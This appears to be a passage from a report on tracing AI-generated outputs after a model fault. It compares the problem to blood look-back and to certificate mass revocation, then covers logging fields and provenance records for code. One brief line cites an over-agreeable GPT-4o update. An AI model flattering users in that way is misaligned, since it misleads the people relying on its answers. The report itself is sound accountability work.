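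The order of these steps is worth copying. A hospital can easily quarantine a bag of blood on suspicion alone and release it if the donor turns out to be healthy. Telling a patient that they may have hepatitis C is more serious, and normally waits for a second, more specific test on the donor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Hepatitis C virus (HCV) "lookback" requirements* (2011) gives hospitals 12 weeks from receiving that result to make reasonable attempts to reach the patient. Where no approved second test is available, the 12 weeks run from the first positive result. A company that suspects a coding model could similarly stop releasing unshipped code from the flaw window on the first day, and wait for firmer evidence before telling customers to replace software they already run.

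Under the regulations, look-back is not legally a recall. An FDA recall generally concerns a product that breaks the rules, whereas an infected donation may have met every requirement at the time. This is a useful precedent for AI outputs, because a developer who merged a model's code after a proper review hasn't necessarily done anything wrong but may still need to be told that the model was compromised.

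A section of the Code of Federal Regulations that has since been removed also required blood banks to review their hepatitis C test records from before 20 February 2008. They had until 19 February 2009 to finish. The review covered computerised records of any age, but other records only back to 1 January 1988, presumably because somebody would have had to read the paper ones. The chance of finding an infected donation from 1985 therefore depended on whether the blood bank had put its results on a computer.

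Look-back works for blood partly because the chain from donor to patient is short. A donation becomes a few components, and most of them go to one patient each, although companies pool plasma from many donors to make medicines. Hospitals also have to record which patient received which unit. A piece of AI-written code can go into any number of products, and few deployers record where each piece goes. If a model is compromised, tracing it from the provider to the deployers should be about as easy as it is for blood, but tracing its output from there would usually be much harder.

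### Certificates for websites

A certificate is a small file that ties a website's domain name to a cryptographic key, so that a browser can check that it has reached the real site. Companies and charities called certificate authorities issue these files after their software checks that the applicant controls the domain. A bug in that software can produce thousands or millions of improper certificates that look normal and sit on servers the authority doesn't run. An AI provider whose model has been writing flawed code faces a very similar problem.

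Each certificate has a serial number, and the authority has a record of every one it issued. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs run by independent organisations, also contains over 2.5 billion certificates issued since 2013. Anyone can use it to see which authority issued a certificate, when, and for which domain. The logs are append-only, and their linked hashes let outsiders detect changes to old entries. Services called monitors alert domain owners to each new certificate for their domain.

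The public logs do not show how the authority checked the domain, so an authority needs sufficiently detailed internal logs to find the certificates affected by a bug. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, learned this through bugs in its handling of CAA records, which domain owners publish to say which authorities may issue certificates for their domains. In 2015 it issued some certificates despite failed CAA checks, and its *CAA Check Incident* (2015) reports that its audit logs were good enough to identify exactly which requests were involved. In 2018 its software was ignoring any CAA tag that was not in lower case. Engineers fixed this within hours, but the logs had not kept the distinction between upper and lower case, which their designers could not easily have known would matter. *2018.05.18 CAA tag value case sensitivity incident* (2018) says that Let's Encrypt therefore could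 not tell from the logs whether the bug had affected other certificates.

When an authority finds a faulty certificate, it revokes it by publishing its serial number on a list of certificates that browsers should no longer trust. The CA/Browser Forum (2026), an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, gives an authority 24 hours to do this if, for example, someone has stolen the website's key or the check on the domain was unreliable, and five days for many other faults, such as inaccurate information. A key generated by a flawed method is reason enough to revoke, and some weak keys can be recognised without any records. When somebody reports a problem, the authority has 24 hours to investigate and send preliminary findings.

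### Let's Encrypt, 2020

A Let's Encrypt certificate can cover several domain names. Let's Encrypt treated its check of a domain as valid for 30 days, but it had to check the CAA record again if more than eight hours had passed. Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) reports that if ten names needed a second check, the software picked one of them and checked it ten times. Let's Encrypt could therefore issue a certificate for a domain even if the owner had published a CAA record forbidding this after the first check.

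Let's Encrypt's engineers confirmed the bug at 03:08 on 29 February 2020, stopped issuing certificates two minutes later and had a fix running by 05:22. Their early investigation suggested that the bug dated from 25 July 2019, about seven months earlier. Because the certificates last 90 days, most of those from the early months had already expired. That left 3,048,289 affected certificates, 2.6% of all active ones.

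When the bug was discovered, only 445 of the affected certificates, or about one in 6,850, had a CAA record that forbade Let's Encrypt from issuing them. This is an imperfect count of the improper certificates, since an owner could have added or removed a record after issuance, but it shows that they were a small fraction of the total. Let's Encrypt could not narrow the list much further, because the missing check would have shown which certificates were improper.

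Let's Encrypt (2020) helped website owners find out whether they were affected by publishing the serial number of every affected certificate, offering an online tool that checked a website's current certificate, and emailing the owners whose addresses it had. AI providers could do something similar with request IDs. A customer would paste in an ID, or a file of them, and learn whether the flawed version had handled those calls. The provider would not need to know where the outputs had gone, and customers it could not reach by email could check for themselves.

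The deadline for revocation was 03:00 on 5 March, five days after the discovery. In *Incomplete revocation for CAA rechecking bug*, on Mozilla's public bug tracker, the Let's Encrypt representative jaas asked for an exemption, arguing that the risk was tiny and the disruption would be huge. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, replied that it doesn't grant exceptions and that a certificate authority must decide for itself whether following the rule would do more harm than breaking it. By the deadline, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 certificates, or 56%. It left the other 1,336,893 unrevoked because most were still in use. It argued mainly that visitors who met a revocation error would look up how to switch off the check, and most would never switch it back on.

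Staff then looked twice a week for certificates that owners had replaced, and revoked those. The tracker shows how many remained, and how many would have remained if Let's Encrypt had simply waited for them to expire:

| Date in 2020 | Affected certificates still valid | Forecast with no further revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March (deadline) | 1,336,893 | – |
| 27 March | 685,234 | 870,074 |
| 13 April | 496,523 | 726,022 |
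| 4 May | 124,940 | 532,821 |
| 26 May | 18,111 | 145,672 |
| 29 May | 0 | 0 |

Let's Encrypt's completion rate, the share of affected items that have been dealt with, was 56% after five days, 78% after four weeks and 96% after nine. Those are good figures, given that many website owners had to act themselves. But Let's Encrypt had a rare advantage, because its certificates would all have expired by the end of May even if nobody had acted, whereas code, contracts and loan decisions have no such time limit.

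Let's Encrypt also blamed the shortfall on the fact that most website owners have nobody on call around the clock, so asking them to hurry could not be enough. It decided it needed a way to alert an owner's server directly so the server could replace the certificate automatically.

### DigiCert, 2024

DigiCert, a large commercial authority, ran into the same difficulty four years later with far fewer certificates. To check a domain, DigiCert sometimes gives the applicant a random value to add to the domain's public address records as the name of a subdomain. The industry's rules require an underscore in front of the value. When DigiCert moved this function from an old system to a new one in 2019, one part of the new system left out the step that added the underscore. Rowley's *Random value in CNAME without underscore prefix*, DigiCert's report on Mozilla's tracker, explains that a later project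 to simplify the software fixed the bug by accident. DigiCert learned about the bug only when an outsider reported it, and admitted that it had failed to take such reports seriously when they didn't include serial numbers.

People disagreed about how much a missing underscore matters. DigiCert told the public that the danger was a random value matching a real subdomain, which is practically impossible. A critic on the tracker said the rule protects services that let strangers create subdomains, because those services can reserve names that begin with an underscore. Without the underscore, a stranger could create the right subdomain and obtain a certificate for one of the service's domains. The critic's account is more convincing because it explains why the rule requires an underscore in particular. Anyone who warns customers about a flaw needs to describe the danger accurately, since customers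 will decide how quickly to act based on how serious they think it is.

DigiCert counted 83,267 affected certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. Some were fine, but the system had not adequately stored whether each random value had an underscore, so DigiCert treated every current certificate from that method and system as faulty. The first list also missed 1,308 email certificates, about 1.5% of the eventual total, which DigiCert revoked several days later. Outsiders could partly check the list. One looked up the serial numbers DigiCert had published and found public records for all but 137, but could not tell from those records whether other certificates belonged on the list.

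DigiCert planned to revoke all the affected certificates within 24 hours and said at first that it expected no delay. Producing the list and emailing customers took about 20 hours from the preliminary report, early on 29 July 2024. *Delayed revocation of 1910322* (Rowley, 2024) explains that only one team could extract the data and that this team was not readily available when the problem came to light. Once the team started, the search went quickly. Companies that keep good logs of AI use could easily face the same delay if the only people who can search them are off duty.

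DigiCert's notices did not work well. Some customers mistook the email for phishing, and others said it never arrived. DigiCert also put a message in its customer portal, but customers who didn't log in that week missed it, and some resellers didn't pass the warning on. Few customers had software that could replace certificates automatically, and some of those that did still could not finish in a day.

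One customer, Alegeus, which runs healthcare accounts, went to court. According to CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides from an industry meeting, Alegeus received the notice on the evening of 29 July and filed its request the next morning. By mid-afternoon, about 20 hours after the notice, a judge had ordered DigiCert not to revoke the company's certificates. Courts can grant such orders in an emergency before hearing the other side. Alegeus argued that revocation would cut millions of people off from their healthcare accounts, that DigiCert had broken its contract by supplying improper certificates, and that a seven-day delay would hurt nobody. According to the slides, however, customers agree to immediate revocation when the rules require it, and the court had not seen all the contract documents.

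The order covered only one customer, but DigiCert had also been hearing from hospitals, telecoms companies and other operators of critical services that could not replace their certificates in time. About an hour after the order, it extended the deadline to five days, intending to allow the extra time only in exceptional circumstances. Once customers learned that exceptions were possible, so many claimed one that staff could not judge the claims fast enough. On 1 August, DigiCert stopped judging claims and postponed revocation for everyone who had not finished replacing their certificates. It counted all 83,267 certificates as having missed the 24-hour deadline, and had revoked them all by 3 August.

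Some participants on the tracker thought DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards. That would have met the deadline and avoided the court case, but it would have broken services that people depend on. AI providers don't have that choice, because they can't remove a function from a customer's code base the way a certificate authority can disable a certificate without its owner's help. They can only warn customers and help them, so DigiCert's difficulties with email deserve at least as much attention as its difficulties with the court.

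Both cases also suggest that low precision makes people less willing to repair. Let's Encrypt asked for an exemption because it believed nearly all the listed certificates were harmless, and DigiCert's public account of the risk gave customers little reason to hurry. If a provider asked thousands of companies to rewrite code because one function in 7,000 might be insecure, most would probably do nothing. More detailed records would shorten the list and make people more likely to act on it.

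### What the certificate industry changed

CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) requires every certificate authority to have a mass revocation plan and to test it every year without revoking any live certificates. It passed in July with 29 authorities in favour, none against and one abstention, and Cisco, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it. The plan must set measurable thresholds for starting a mass revocation and target times for each stage, and state which steps are automatic and how the authority keeps customers' contact details up to date. An AI provider could adopt most of these requirements unchanged. Keeping contact details current may matter most, since the address a customer gave when opening an account three years ago may well belong to someone who has left.

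The industry is also shortening the maximum life of certificates, which fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Frequent replacement pushes website owners to automate the work, which DigiCert's customers had not done, and any faulty certificate that a search misses will expire within weeks. Some AI outputs could expire too. A company could make a new decision on each customer's risk rating every six months, so that a rating from a flawed model would not last indefinitely. This would be far too much work for most code and documents.

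Finally, the industry has changed what authorities must log. The old rules required an authority to record the method it used to check each domain, "including relevant BR version number", meaning the edition of the rules in force. The CA/Browser Forum (2026) replaced this wording, partly because it was unclear where authorities were supposed to keep the record. Since 15 July 2026, authorities have had to log the information they checked and the method they used. The forum later made the same change for email certificates, noting that the version number had been unclear and impossible to enforce. The method, together with the date and time that authorities already had to log, is enough to work out which rules applied.

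## How precisely must a record name the model behind an artifact?

A record is detailed enough if people can search it to separate the outputs a flaw affected from the rest. The detail needed depends on the flaw. DeepSeek-R1's insecure code comes from the weights, so people could find it by searching for the model version. But the Claude requests that went to the wrong servers in August 2025 carried the same model name as all the others, so that search would be nearly useless for finding them. Designers have to choose a record's fields before they know what the next flaw will be, and usually no one can fill in a missing field afterwards.

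### Names for the model

The least detailed useful record names only the product, such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, which at least shows which company to ask. Many organisations don't have even this in one place. Soto Valero (2026), in *Your Model Is a Dependency*, cites a benchmark of 26 systemically important banks. Fewer than half had a central AI inventory kept with software tools, and 46% had had an AI-related issue or incident in the previous year. When a critical flaw in the logging library Log4j became public in December 2021, teams with an inventory of their software could tell within hours where they used it, while everyone else had to search their code.

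A product name usually covers several models. In April 2026, a Claude Code user could be working with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. A family name such as GPT-4o is narrower, but OpenAI kept that name both when it released the over-agreeable update of April 2025 and when it withdrew the update. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe a more serious case. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings and a group of US state attorneys general demanded action, yet it remains unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

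Aliases and snapshots have close equivalents in Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. A branch name moves to the newest commit by design, as an alias moves to the newest model. A tag marks a fixed point such as a release, but only by convention, because a developer can move it. A snapshot name likewise stays fixed only if the provider keeps its promise. Git calculates a commit's hash from the commit's contents, so the hash can't later refer to a different commit.

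Ristea and Mavroudis use this comparison to define when an identifier is good enough. They call an identifier stable over a context if it leads to the same system configuration on every occasion in that context. The context can be a period of time, a region or a group of users. By this definition, the name "Claude Sonnet 4" was unstable in August 2025, because two customers who sent requests in the same second could reach differently configured servers.

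A snapshot name fixes only the model's weights, and only if the provider keeps its promise not to change them. Soto Valero writes that pinning a model's name does not pin "the computation behind it." Zhu and Zhang (2026) report in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* that Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that a fixed model name does not fix the behaviour a customer sees.

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can record a hash of its weights, which is as exact as a Git commit hash. But people often run altered copies. A quantised copy stores each weight with fewer bits so the model runs faster or on cheaper hardware. A fine-tuned copy has been trained further, usually on the deployer's own data. Either copy's hash bears no resemblance to the original's. Cesarano and Monperrus also list adapters, which are small files of extra weights that work only with a particular base model,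 and merged models, which combine several others. They point out that no software tracks which adapter belongs with which base.

A record for an altered copy needs the copy's own hash and the hash of every model it came from. If it lists only the copy's hash, a search for a flawed original will miss the copy. If it lists only the original's hash, and somebody damaged a sound model while quantising it, a search will flag everyone who used that model, including people whose copies were fine. Cesarano and Monperrus note that converting a model to another file format typically gives the same result each time, whereas fine-tuning doesn't. An investigator can therefore often check the record of a converted copy by repeating the conversion, but has to trust the stated parent of a fine-tuned copy.

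### Servers, settings and software

The same weights can give different answers on different serving software. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares a Qwen model's answers on two backends, the software that does a model's calculations. Where the answers differed, they diverged at a median of about 224 characters in. Accuracy on one set of 256 questions changed by 2.3 percentage points, or about six questions. As the paper says, this doesn't establish which backend is better. It does conclude that nobody can reproduce a result byte for byte without a record of the backend and its version.

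A provider with many servers needs to record both the software build and the pool, or group of servers, that handled each request, because different pools can run different builds or settings at the same time. These two fields still don't capture anything that changes between requests. Anthropic found that its compiler fault of August 2025 appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran just before it and whether debugging tools were on. With a record of the build, investigators could have listed the outputs that might be affected, but they could not have told which ones were.

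The system prompt needs its own version number or hash, since a provider can change it without touching the weights or the servers. For the same reason, so does any collection of documents the system searches before answering. Cesarano and Monperrus note that such collections are often updated continuously, on a different schedule from the model. If somebody adds a wrong dosage table to a hospital's collection on Monday and removes it on Thursday, nobody will be able to tell from the model version or the system prompt which answers relied on it.

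A record must state the reasoning effort level that the system applied. Recording only "default" has the same problem as recording an alias, because its meaning can change. In Claude Code, it changed twice in the spring of 2026. By late April, according to Anthropic, it also depended on the model, meaning high for most models and xhigh, a higher setting, for Opus 4.7.

The client version is the version of the program on the user's side, such as Claude Code. This field matters when the fault is in how the program talks to the model. In the bug that discarded Claude's reasoning, Claude Code instructed the API in each affected request to keep only the latest block of reasoning. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 2.1.101. Searching by client version alone would still flag sessions that never sat idle long enough to trigger the bug.

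The most specific identifier is a request ID, which identifies a single call. It's an arbitrary string, so it is only useful to someone who can look it up in a log. One ID may also cover too little, because an agent may make dozens of calls to produce one file. If an agent makes 50 calls and each has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.992^50, or about 33%. Anthropic's routing was sticky, meaning calls in one session tended to go to the same place, so far fewer files would have been affected, though each more heavily. Either way, a record that keeps only the last request ID for each file would miss most of the calls that produced it.

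For each of the six Anthropic faults of 2025 and 2026, some field would have isolated the affected outputs or at least narrowed the search:

| Fault | Field that would have isolated it | Who could have recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, August to September 2025 | Server pool | Anthropic |
| Corrupted output, August to September 2025 | Version of the server's settings | Anthropic |
| Compiler fault, August to September 2025 | Software build and batch size, for a partial answer | Anthropic |
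| Lower default effort, March to April 2026 | Reasoning effort applied | Anthropic or the user |
| Lost reasoning, March to April 2026 | Client version and idle time | Anthropic or the user |
| Brevity instruction, April 2026 | System prompt version | Anthropic, or the user through the client version |

None of the six faults required a more precise name for the weights. Customers could have recorded the fields themselves for the 2026 faults, because the changes were in a program running on their own computers. For the 2025 faults, they depended entirely on Anthropic for that information.

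### Completeness and precision

Written as formulas, completeness and precision give a way to compare records of different detail:

completeness = affected artifacts that the trace flags ÷ all affected artifacts

precision = affected artifacts that the trace flags ÷ all artifacts that the trace flags

Suppose a firm holds 100,000 outputs from one model version, and the provider announces that it misrouted 0.8% of that version's requests. Assume for now that the misrouted requests were spread evenly over customers and time, so 800 of the firm's outputs are affected. The firm has to flag all 100,000 if it recorded only the model version, but can flag just the 800 if it also recorded the server pool.

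| Record and search | Outputs flagged | Affected outputs among them | Completeness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, check all | 100,000 | 800 | 100% | 0.8% |
| Model version, check a random 5,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 5% | 0.8% |
| Server pool | 800 | 800 | 100% | 100% |
| Server pool, missing for 30% of outputs | 560 | 560 | 70% | 100% |

At five minutes per output, checking everything would take about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of one person's work. Checking the 800 would take 67 hours. Hardly any firm would check everything, so the perfect completeness in the first row is mostly theoretical. In practice, a firm with a version-level record would do a partial check like the random 5,000, which finds one in twenty of the affected outputs.

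The last row is the most worrying because every output the reviewers flagged would turn out to be misrouted, and nothing on their list would reveal the 240 they had missed. They would need to count the outputs with no recorded server pool.

The estimate of 800 affected outputs depends heavily on the assumption of an even spread. If a firm had produced its 100,000 outputs in the worst hour of 31 August 2025, when 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, about 16,000 would have been affected. Sticky routing also clumps the affected outputs. If the outputs came from 5,000 conversations of 20 messages each, and each conversation went entirely to one pool, the expected number would still be 800, but the true number could easily be anywhere from about 550 to 1,050. With independent routing, it would usually be within about 55 of 800. A firm therefore can't safely stop searching once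 it has found the expected number.

These figures count an output as affected if it went to the wrong server. If only a quarter of the misrouted outputs were worse as a result, the server-pool search would have a precision of 25% for bad outputs, still about 125 times that of the version-level search.

### What customers can record today

OpenAI has come closest to giving customers a server-level field. Its `system_fingerprint` is a short code in each API response that identifies the configuration behind that response. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the field is meant to show when something has changed, and that users can't request an earlier fingerprint. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of the field from six model names over two months. None of the names, including the dated snapshots, had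 a stable enough fingerprint.

Ristea and Mavroudis count these frequent changes as a failure, because a safety evaluator wants a name that keeps referring to the system they tested. For tracing, a fingerprint that changes often is helpful, just as hourly lot codes help a jam factory. If OpenAI found a fault and published the affected fingerprints, customers could search their logs for them. This would work only if the fingerprint changed with every setting that matters, which customers can't check. The method may soon be unavailable anyway, since OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on it, and its newer Responses API doesn't return it.

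Customers can also watch for changes from outside. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes sending a fixed set of prompts to an endpoint (the address that receives a model's requests), 800 short requests in all, and comparing the pattern of answers with earlier ones. Repeating this gives a dated list of changes, which a deployer could store alongside its own outputs. This method would probably have missed the first weeks of misrouting, when the rate was 0.8%. About six of the 800 test requests would have gone to the wrong servers, too few to shift the overall pattern much.

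OpenTelemetry records the requested model name in `gen_ai.request.model` and the returned name in `gen_ai.response.model`. The returned name may identify a dated snapshot even when the customer asked for an alias. But the response field holds only the name the provider returned, and that name is the same for two requests that reach different server pools.

Vincent Schmalbach's *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, from May 2026, proposes attaching a "route receipt" to each answer. A company could pass the receipt on to a customer or an auditor, whereas OpenTelemetry's records stay in the systems of whoever runs the software. Five of the ten required fields give the schema version, the receipt ID, the request ID, the time, and whether the model name was fixed, a moving alias or a router's choice. The other five record whether a fallback model was used, whether a safety system intervened, the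 type of region that handled the request, whether the answer was complete, and which details the provider has withheld.

The optional fields include the model requested and the model that actually answered, called the resolved model. Schmalbach illustrates the difference with a fictional company that summarises contracts. The company tested its product using an alias that pointed to a version from 2 March. By the time a customer received a summary that left out an important exception, the alias pointed to a version from 18 April. The receipt for that summary contained both names, so the engineers no longer had to guess which version wrote it. Other optional fields record reasoning effort, tools, capacity tier and the chain of providers that a request passed through.

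The schema makes the resolved model optional, which is a serious weakness for a forward trace. A provider could issue a valid receipt for every answer, and customers still couldn't search by version. The schema also has no field for server pool, software build, system prompt or client version, although providers may add their own extensions. Of the six Anthropic faults, a standard receipt would have shown only the lower reasoning effort, and only if Anthropic had recorded the actual level in the effort field.

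Schmalbach also checked the public documentation of eight platforms and serving programs on 29 April 2026, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None offered a portable receipt for each answer, though most offered parts of one. For example, Amazon Bedrock identified the model its router had chosen, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's responses gave the capacity tier that served the request. The survey covers only public documentation, so a platform may keep better records internally, and the findings are now seven months old.

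### Joining the provider's log to the deployer's

Even perfect fields are of little use if they sit in separate logs that can't be matched. The provider's log has the configuration behind each answer, and the deployer's log has where the answer went. The request ID is the only information in both, so it is needed to link them.

If the provider and the deployer both record request IDs, the provider can pull from its log the IDs of all requests that reached the faulty configuration. The deployer can then search its own records for those IDs to find the matching documents, files or decisions, without needing to know how the provider's servers are arranged.

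The trace's completeness depends on both the provider's and the deployer's logs. Suppose the provider can identify 95% of the faulty requests, and the deployer kept the request ID for 60% of its outputs. If these gaps are unrelated, the trace finds 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%, of the affected outputs. The deployer's log will often be the less complete one, because providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic return each request ID in the API response's header, separately from the text. An application that saves only the text loses the ID.

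Intermediaries can also break the link between an artifact and the model behind it. A company may reach a model through a cloud platform, or through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which by default sends each request to a cheap provider that is working at the time. If the gateway issues its own request IDs, the customer can't match the provider's list of faulty IDs to its own records unless the gateway has kept both. Schmalbach's receipt can list every company in the chain, with the provider and model at each step, but the standard entry for a step has no field for that company's request ID, though one would be easy to add.

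### When does a change need a new identifier?

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017) requires medical software to get a new device identifier when a change alters its original performance, its safety or intended use, or the interpretation of data. Examples include new or modified algorithms, a new operating platform and a new user interface. Minor revisions, such as bug fixes, security patches and efficiency improvements, need only a new production identifier.

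New weights would clearly need a new device identifier under a rule like this. The rule is harder to apply to the changes that caused trouble at Anthropic. For example, the company considered its load-balancing change routine and the clearing of old reasoning an efficiency measure, and a manufacturer applying the EU rule in good faith would probably have classed both as minor.

The changes would still have received new production identifiers, so the requirement to mark even minor revisions is the more useful half of the rule for AI. A provider should automatically give every deployed change its own identifier, whatever effect engineers expect, because their expectations are wrong in cases like these. Repairs need their own identifiers too. When Anthropic replaced its faulty method of picking tokens with an exact one, it warned that outputs might differ slightly and that some users might want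 to adjust their settings.

Under the medical rule, a hospital can read a program's version off the screen because its copy stays the same until somebody updates it. But an AI provider may run several configurations at once and send a customer to a different one each minute, so an identifier published in release notes is not enough. The provider has to attach one to each response.

### What detailed records cost

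A record takes little storage if it leaves out the conversation. It might take 500 bytes to hold a request ID, a time, a model version, codes for the server pool and software build, an effort level and a hash of the system prompt. At a billion calls a year, that comes to 500 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk. Saving a 20-kilobyte system prompt with every call would take 20 TB, but a company can save each distinct prompt once and put only its hash in each record.

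Searching such records can also be fast. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that records what AI agents do and seals the records so that later changes are detectable. In one test, the software searched a set of 10 million links, following them up to five steps outward from a starting point, which is essentially a forward trace. In 99% of cases the search took less than 46 milliseconds.

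Collecting the records was harder. In an experiment with 314 machines, the system lost no submissions, but the slowest 1% took more than 26 seconds. The system could accept only about 62 submissions a second, or roughly five million a day, which is more than most companies would need but far too few for a large provider. Ardebili traces the limit to how the program queues its work, so better engineering could presumably raise it.

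Trade secrecy is a stronger objection. A provider may not want competitors to learn how many server pools it runs, when it changes them or which hardware serves which customers. Schmalbach accepts this and excludes infrastructure layout, routing rules and hidden reasoning from receipts. The receipt must list each withheld field with a reason, such as security or trade secrecy, and an auditor may be allowed to see more than a customer.

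This would make the server pool easy to withhold, which is unfortunate because that field was needed in the misrouting case. But a trace doesn't require a meaningful name for the pool. The provider could return an arbitrary code, scrambled differently for each customer so that customers can't combine their codes to map its servers. If a fault appeared, the provider would tell each customer which codes to search for. It could also return only the request ID and do the matching itself, but customers would then have to trust it to keep its log and search it properly.

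People are most likely to overlook the risk that a detailed record creates false confidence. Zhu and Zhang asked a hosted model to rank ten candidates, then sent 100 identical requests again the next day. Every field they could record was the same, yet 22 of the rankings changed. Requests repeated on the same day agreed about equally often, so the one-day gap was not the cause. Across four providers, none of the returned fields predicted how stable the answers would be. Most of the candidates were practically tied, so tiny numerical differences between runs could reorder them even if no provider had changed its configuration. Matching records therefore don't guarantee matching behaviour, and rerunning a prompt is a poor way to test whether an old output came from a faulty server.

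A log can also be wrong about where a request went. If the router records where it meant to send each request, the log won't show misrouting, so the server that does the work should write the entry. Signatures don't solve this, because they prove only that nobody has altered the record since it was signed. Ardebili says that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and no later check will catch it. In its tests, NovaFabric captured every model call but only about 65% of the kinds of evidence that each test was supposed to produce.

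A provider that doesn't log its routing should therefore record that the information is missing. Schmalbach's schema allows "unknown" for whether a fallback model was used, and "not collected" as the reason a field is missing. If software filled in "none" whenever it had no information, someone tracing a flaw would rule out outputs that nobody had checked.

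## Which records show what model wrote a piece of code?

Code is the easiest kind of artifact to trace, because most programmers already keep a full history of it in Git. Each commit records the changed lines, the author's name, the date, a hash and a message explaining the change, and `git blame` shows which commit last changed any line. Programmers can end a commit message with trailers, which are searchable lines in a fixed format, such as `Reviewed-by:` followed by a name.

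Git has no field for recording which model wrote a piece of code. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, points out that git blame shows that somebody changed a line but not whether a person or an AI changed it. Developers add this information in several ways, from one line in the commit message to a record of where every line of code came from.

### Co-author trailers

Coding agents that sign their commits usually add a `Co-authored-by:` trailer, which GitHub uses to display a commit's joint authors. Claude Code's trailer commonly reads `Co-authored-by: Claude`, followed by an Anthropic email address. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes two other forms, in which the agent appears as the commit's main author or adds a line such as "Generated by: Claude".

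A developer can list these commits by running `git log -i --grep="co-authored-by: claude"` in a repository. The `-i` makes the search case-insensitive, which matters because agents don't all write the trailer the same way, as *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) observed. A trailer covers the whole commit, including any lines the developer wrote, and the one above gives no model version. A tool can add the version because the text is free-form, but Git doesn't require it.

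Trailers are also easy to change or remove. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text, and that the coding tool Cursor lets users or their administrators turn its trailer off. In the editor Visual Studio Code, the default for naming GitHub Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases. Someone counting commits that credit Copilot over those months could mistake a new default for a change in how much people used Copilot.

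Many teams finish a piece of work with a squash merge, which replaces a series of commits with a single new one and can drop the old trailers. Some code never had a trailer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the examples of inline suggestions and of changes that an AI writes but the developer commits.

### The Linux kernel's tag

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* tells anyone who used AI on a patch to add a trailer with the model's version, in the form `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION`, followed by any specialised analysis tools. The rule shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

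Kernel contributors also add a `Signed-off-by:` line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. AI agents must not add this line. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it, so the kernel records accountability and provenance in separate lines.

If contributors follow the rule, one search of the kernel's history lists every patch a given model helped write. But the rule's example, `Claude:claude-3-opus`, lacks the date that would identify a specific snapshot.

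Kernel developers might drop the model field. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed in July that the trailer be shortened to `Assisted-by: LLM`, as Brauner, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, had suggested in an earlier draft. Ryabitsev (2026) replied that developers could list what the model did, such as design or tests, "without introducing the advertisement or pinning exact models". Another patch would have removed the attribution requirement.

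The complaint about advertising is fair, because a brand name in thousands of kernel commits does promote the product. But dropping the version would make a forward trace take far more work. Suppose 2,000 patches carried the trailer and a flawed model had helped with 100 of them. Developers could review just those 100 if the trailer gave the version, but if it said only `LLM`, they would have to review all 2,000 except any they could rule out by date.

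### Git AI's line-level notes

Git AI is an open-source extension to Git that records which agent wrote each line. Whenever an agent edits a file, the extension compares the file with its previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. It attributes changes made between the agent's edits to the developer. When the developer commits, Git AI stores this attribution in a git note, which is text attached to a commit without changing the commit itself.

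Git AI publishes a sample note for a commit that changed two files. The note attributes 20 lines of the first file and 8 lines of the second to one agent session, and the other 10 lines of the first file to another session. It also lists each session's agent, model and human author, and a link to the conversation. If the second session's model turned out to be flawed, a reviewer would have 10 lines to check, compared with all 38 if the commit had only a co-author trailer.

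Notes can get separated from the code they describe because Git files them under the commit's hash. A squash merge creates a new commit with a new hash, and so does a rebase, in which a developer replays their commits on top of newer work. The old note then stays with a commit that nobody uses any more. Git AI detects these operations and rewrites the notes to match, typically within a tenth of a second. It has a few known gaps, such as the `git mv` command for renaming files.

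This is a good design, but Git AI's *Changelog* shows how hard it is to keep working. Updates to Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor changed the names or formats of their editing commands, and each time Git AI stopped recording some of the agent's edits without warning until its developers noticed. In repositories with around 1,000 commits an hour, some users' notes were lost when many people uploaded at once. Some squash merges dropped notes or attached them to the wrong commits. A recent fix made Copilot sessions in Visual Studio Code report the correct model even when Copilot had chosen it automatically, so some earlier notes presumably name the wrong one.

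These faults, which Git AI's own developers published, are a danger for a forward trace because a line with a lost record looks just like a line that a person wrote. Code pasted from a chat window has the same problem, since Git AI would presumably attribute it to the person who pasted it.

Git doesn't download notes by default when someone copies a repository, so outsiders usually won't have them. That is good for privacy, but a company that buys or reuses the code has to ask for the notes.

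OpenAI hired Git AI's founders in September 2026. *Same mission, bigger stage* (Four Signals, 2026) reproduces a headline that gives the purpose as helping Codex prove its return on investment, which is a different goal from finding flawed code. Git AI's records also cover competitors' agents, including Claude Code. Git AI stores its notes in each customer's own repository by default, so customers would keep them even if OpenAI changed the service. The notes link to full conversations stored elsewhere, and those links could stop working.

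### An Agent Trace record

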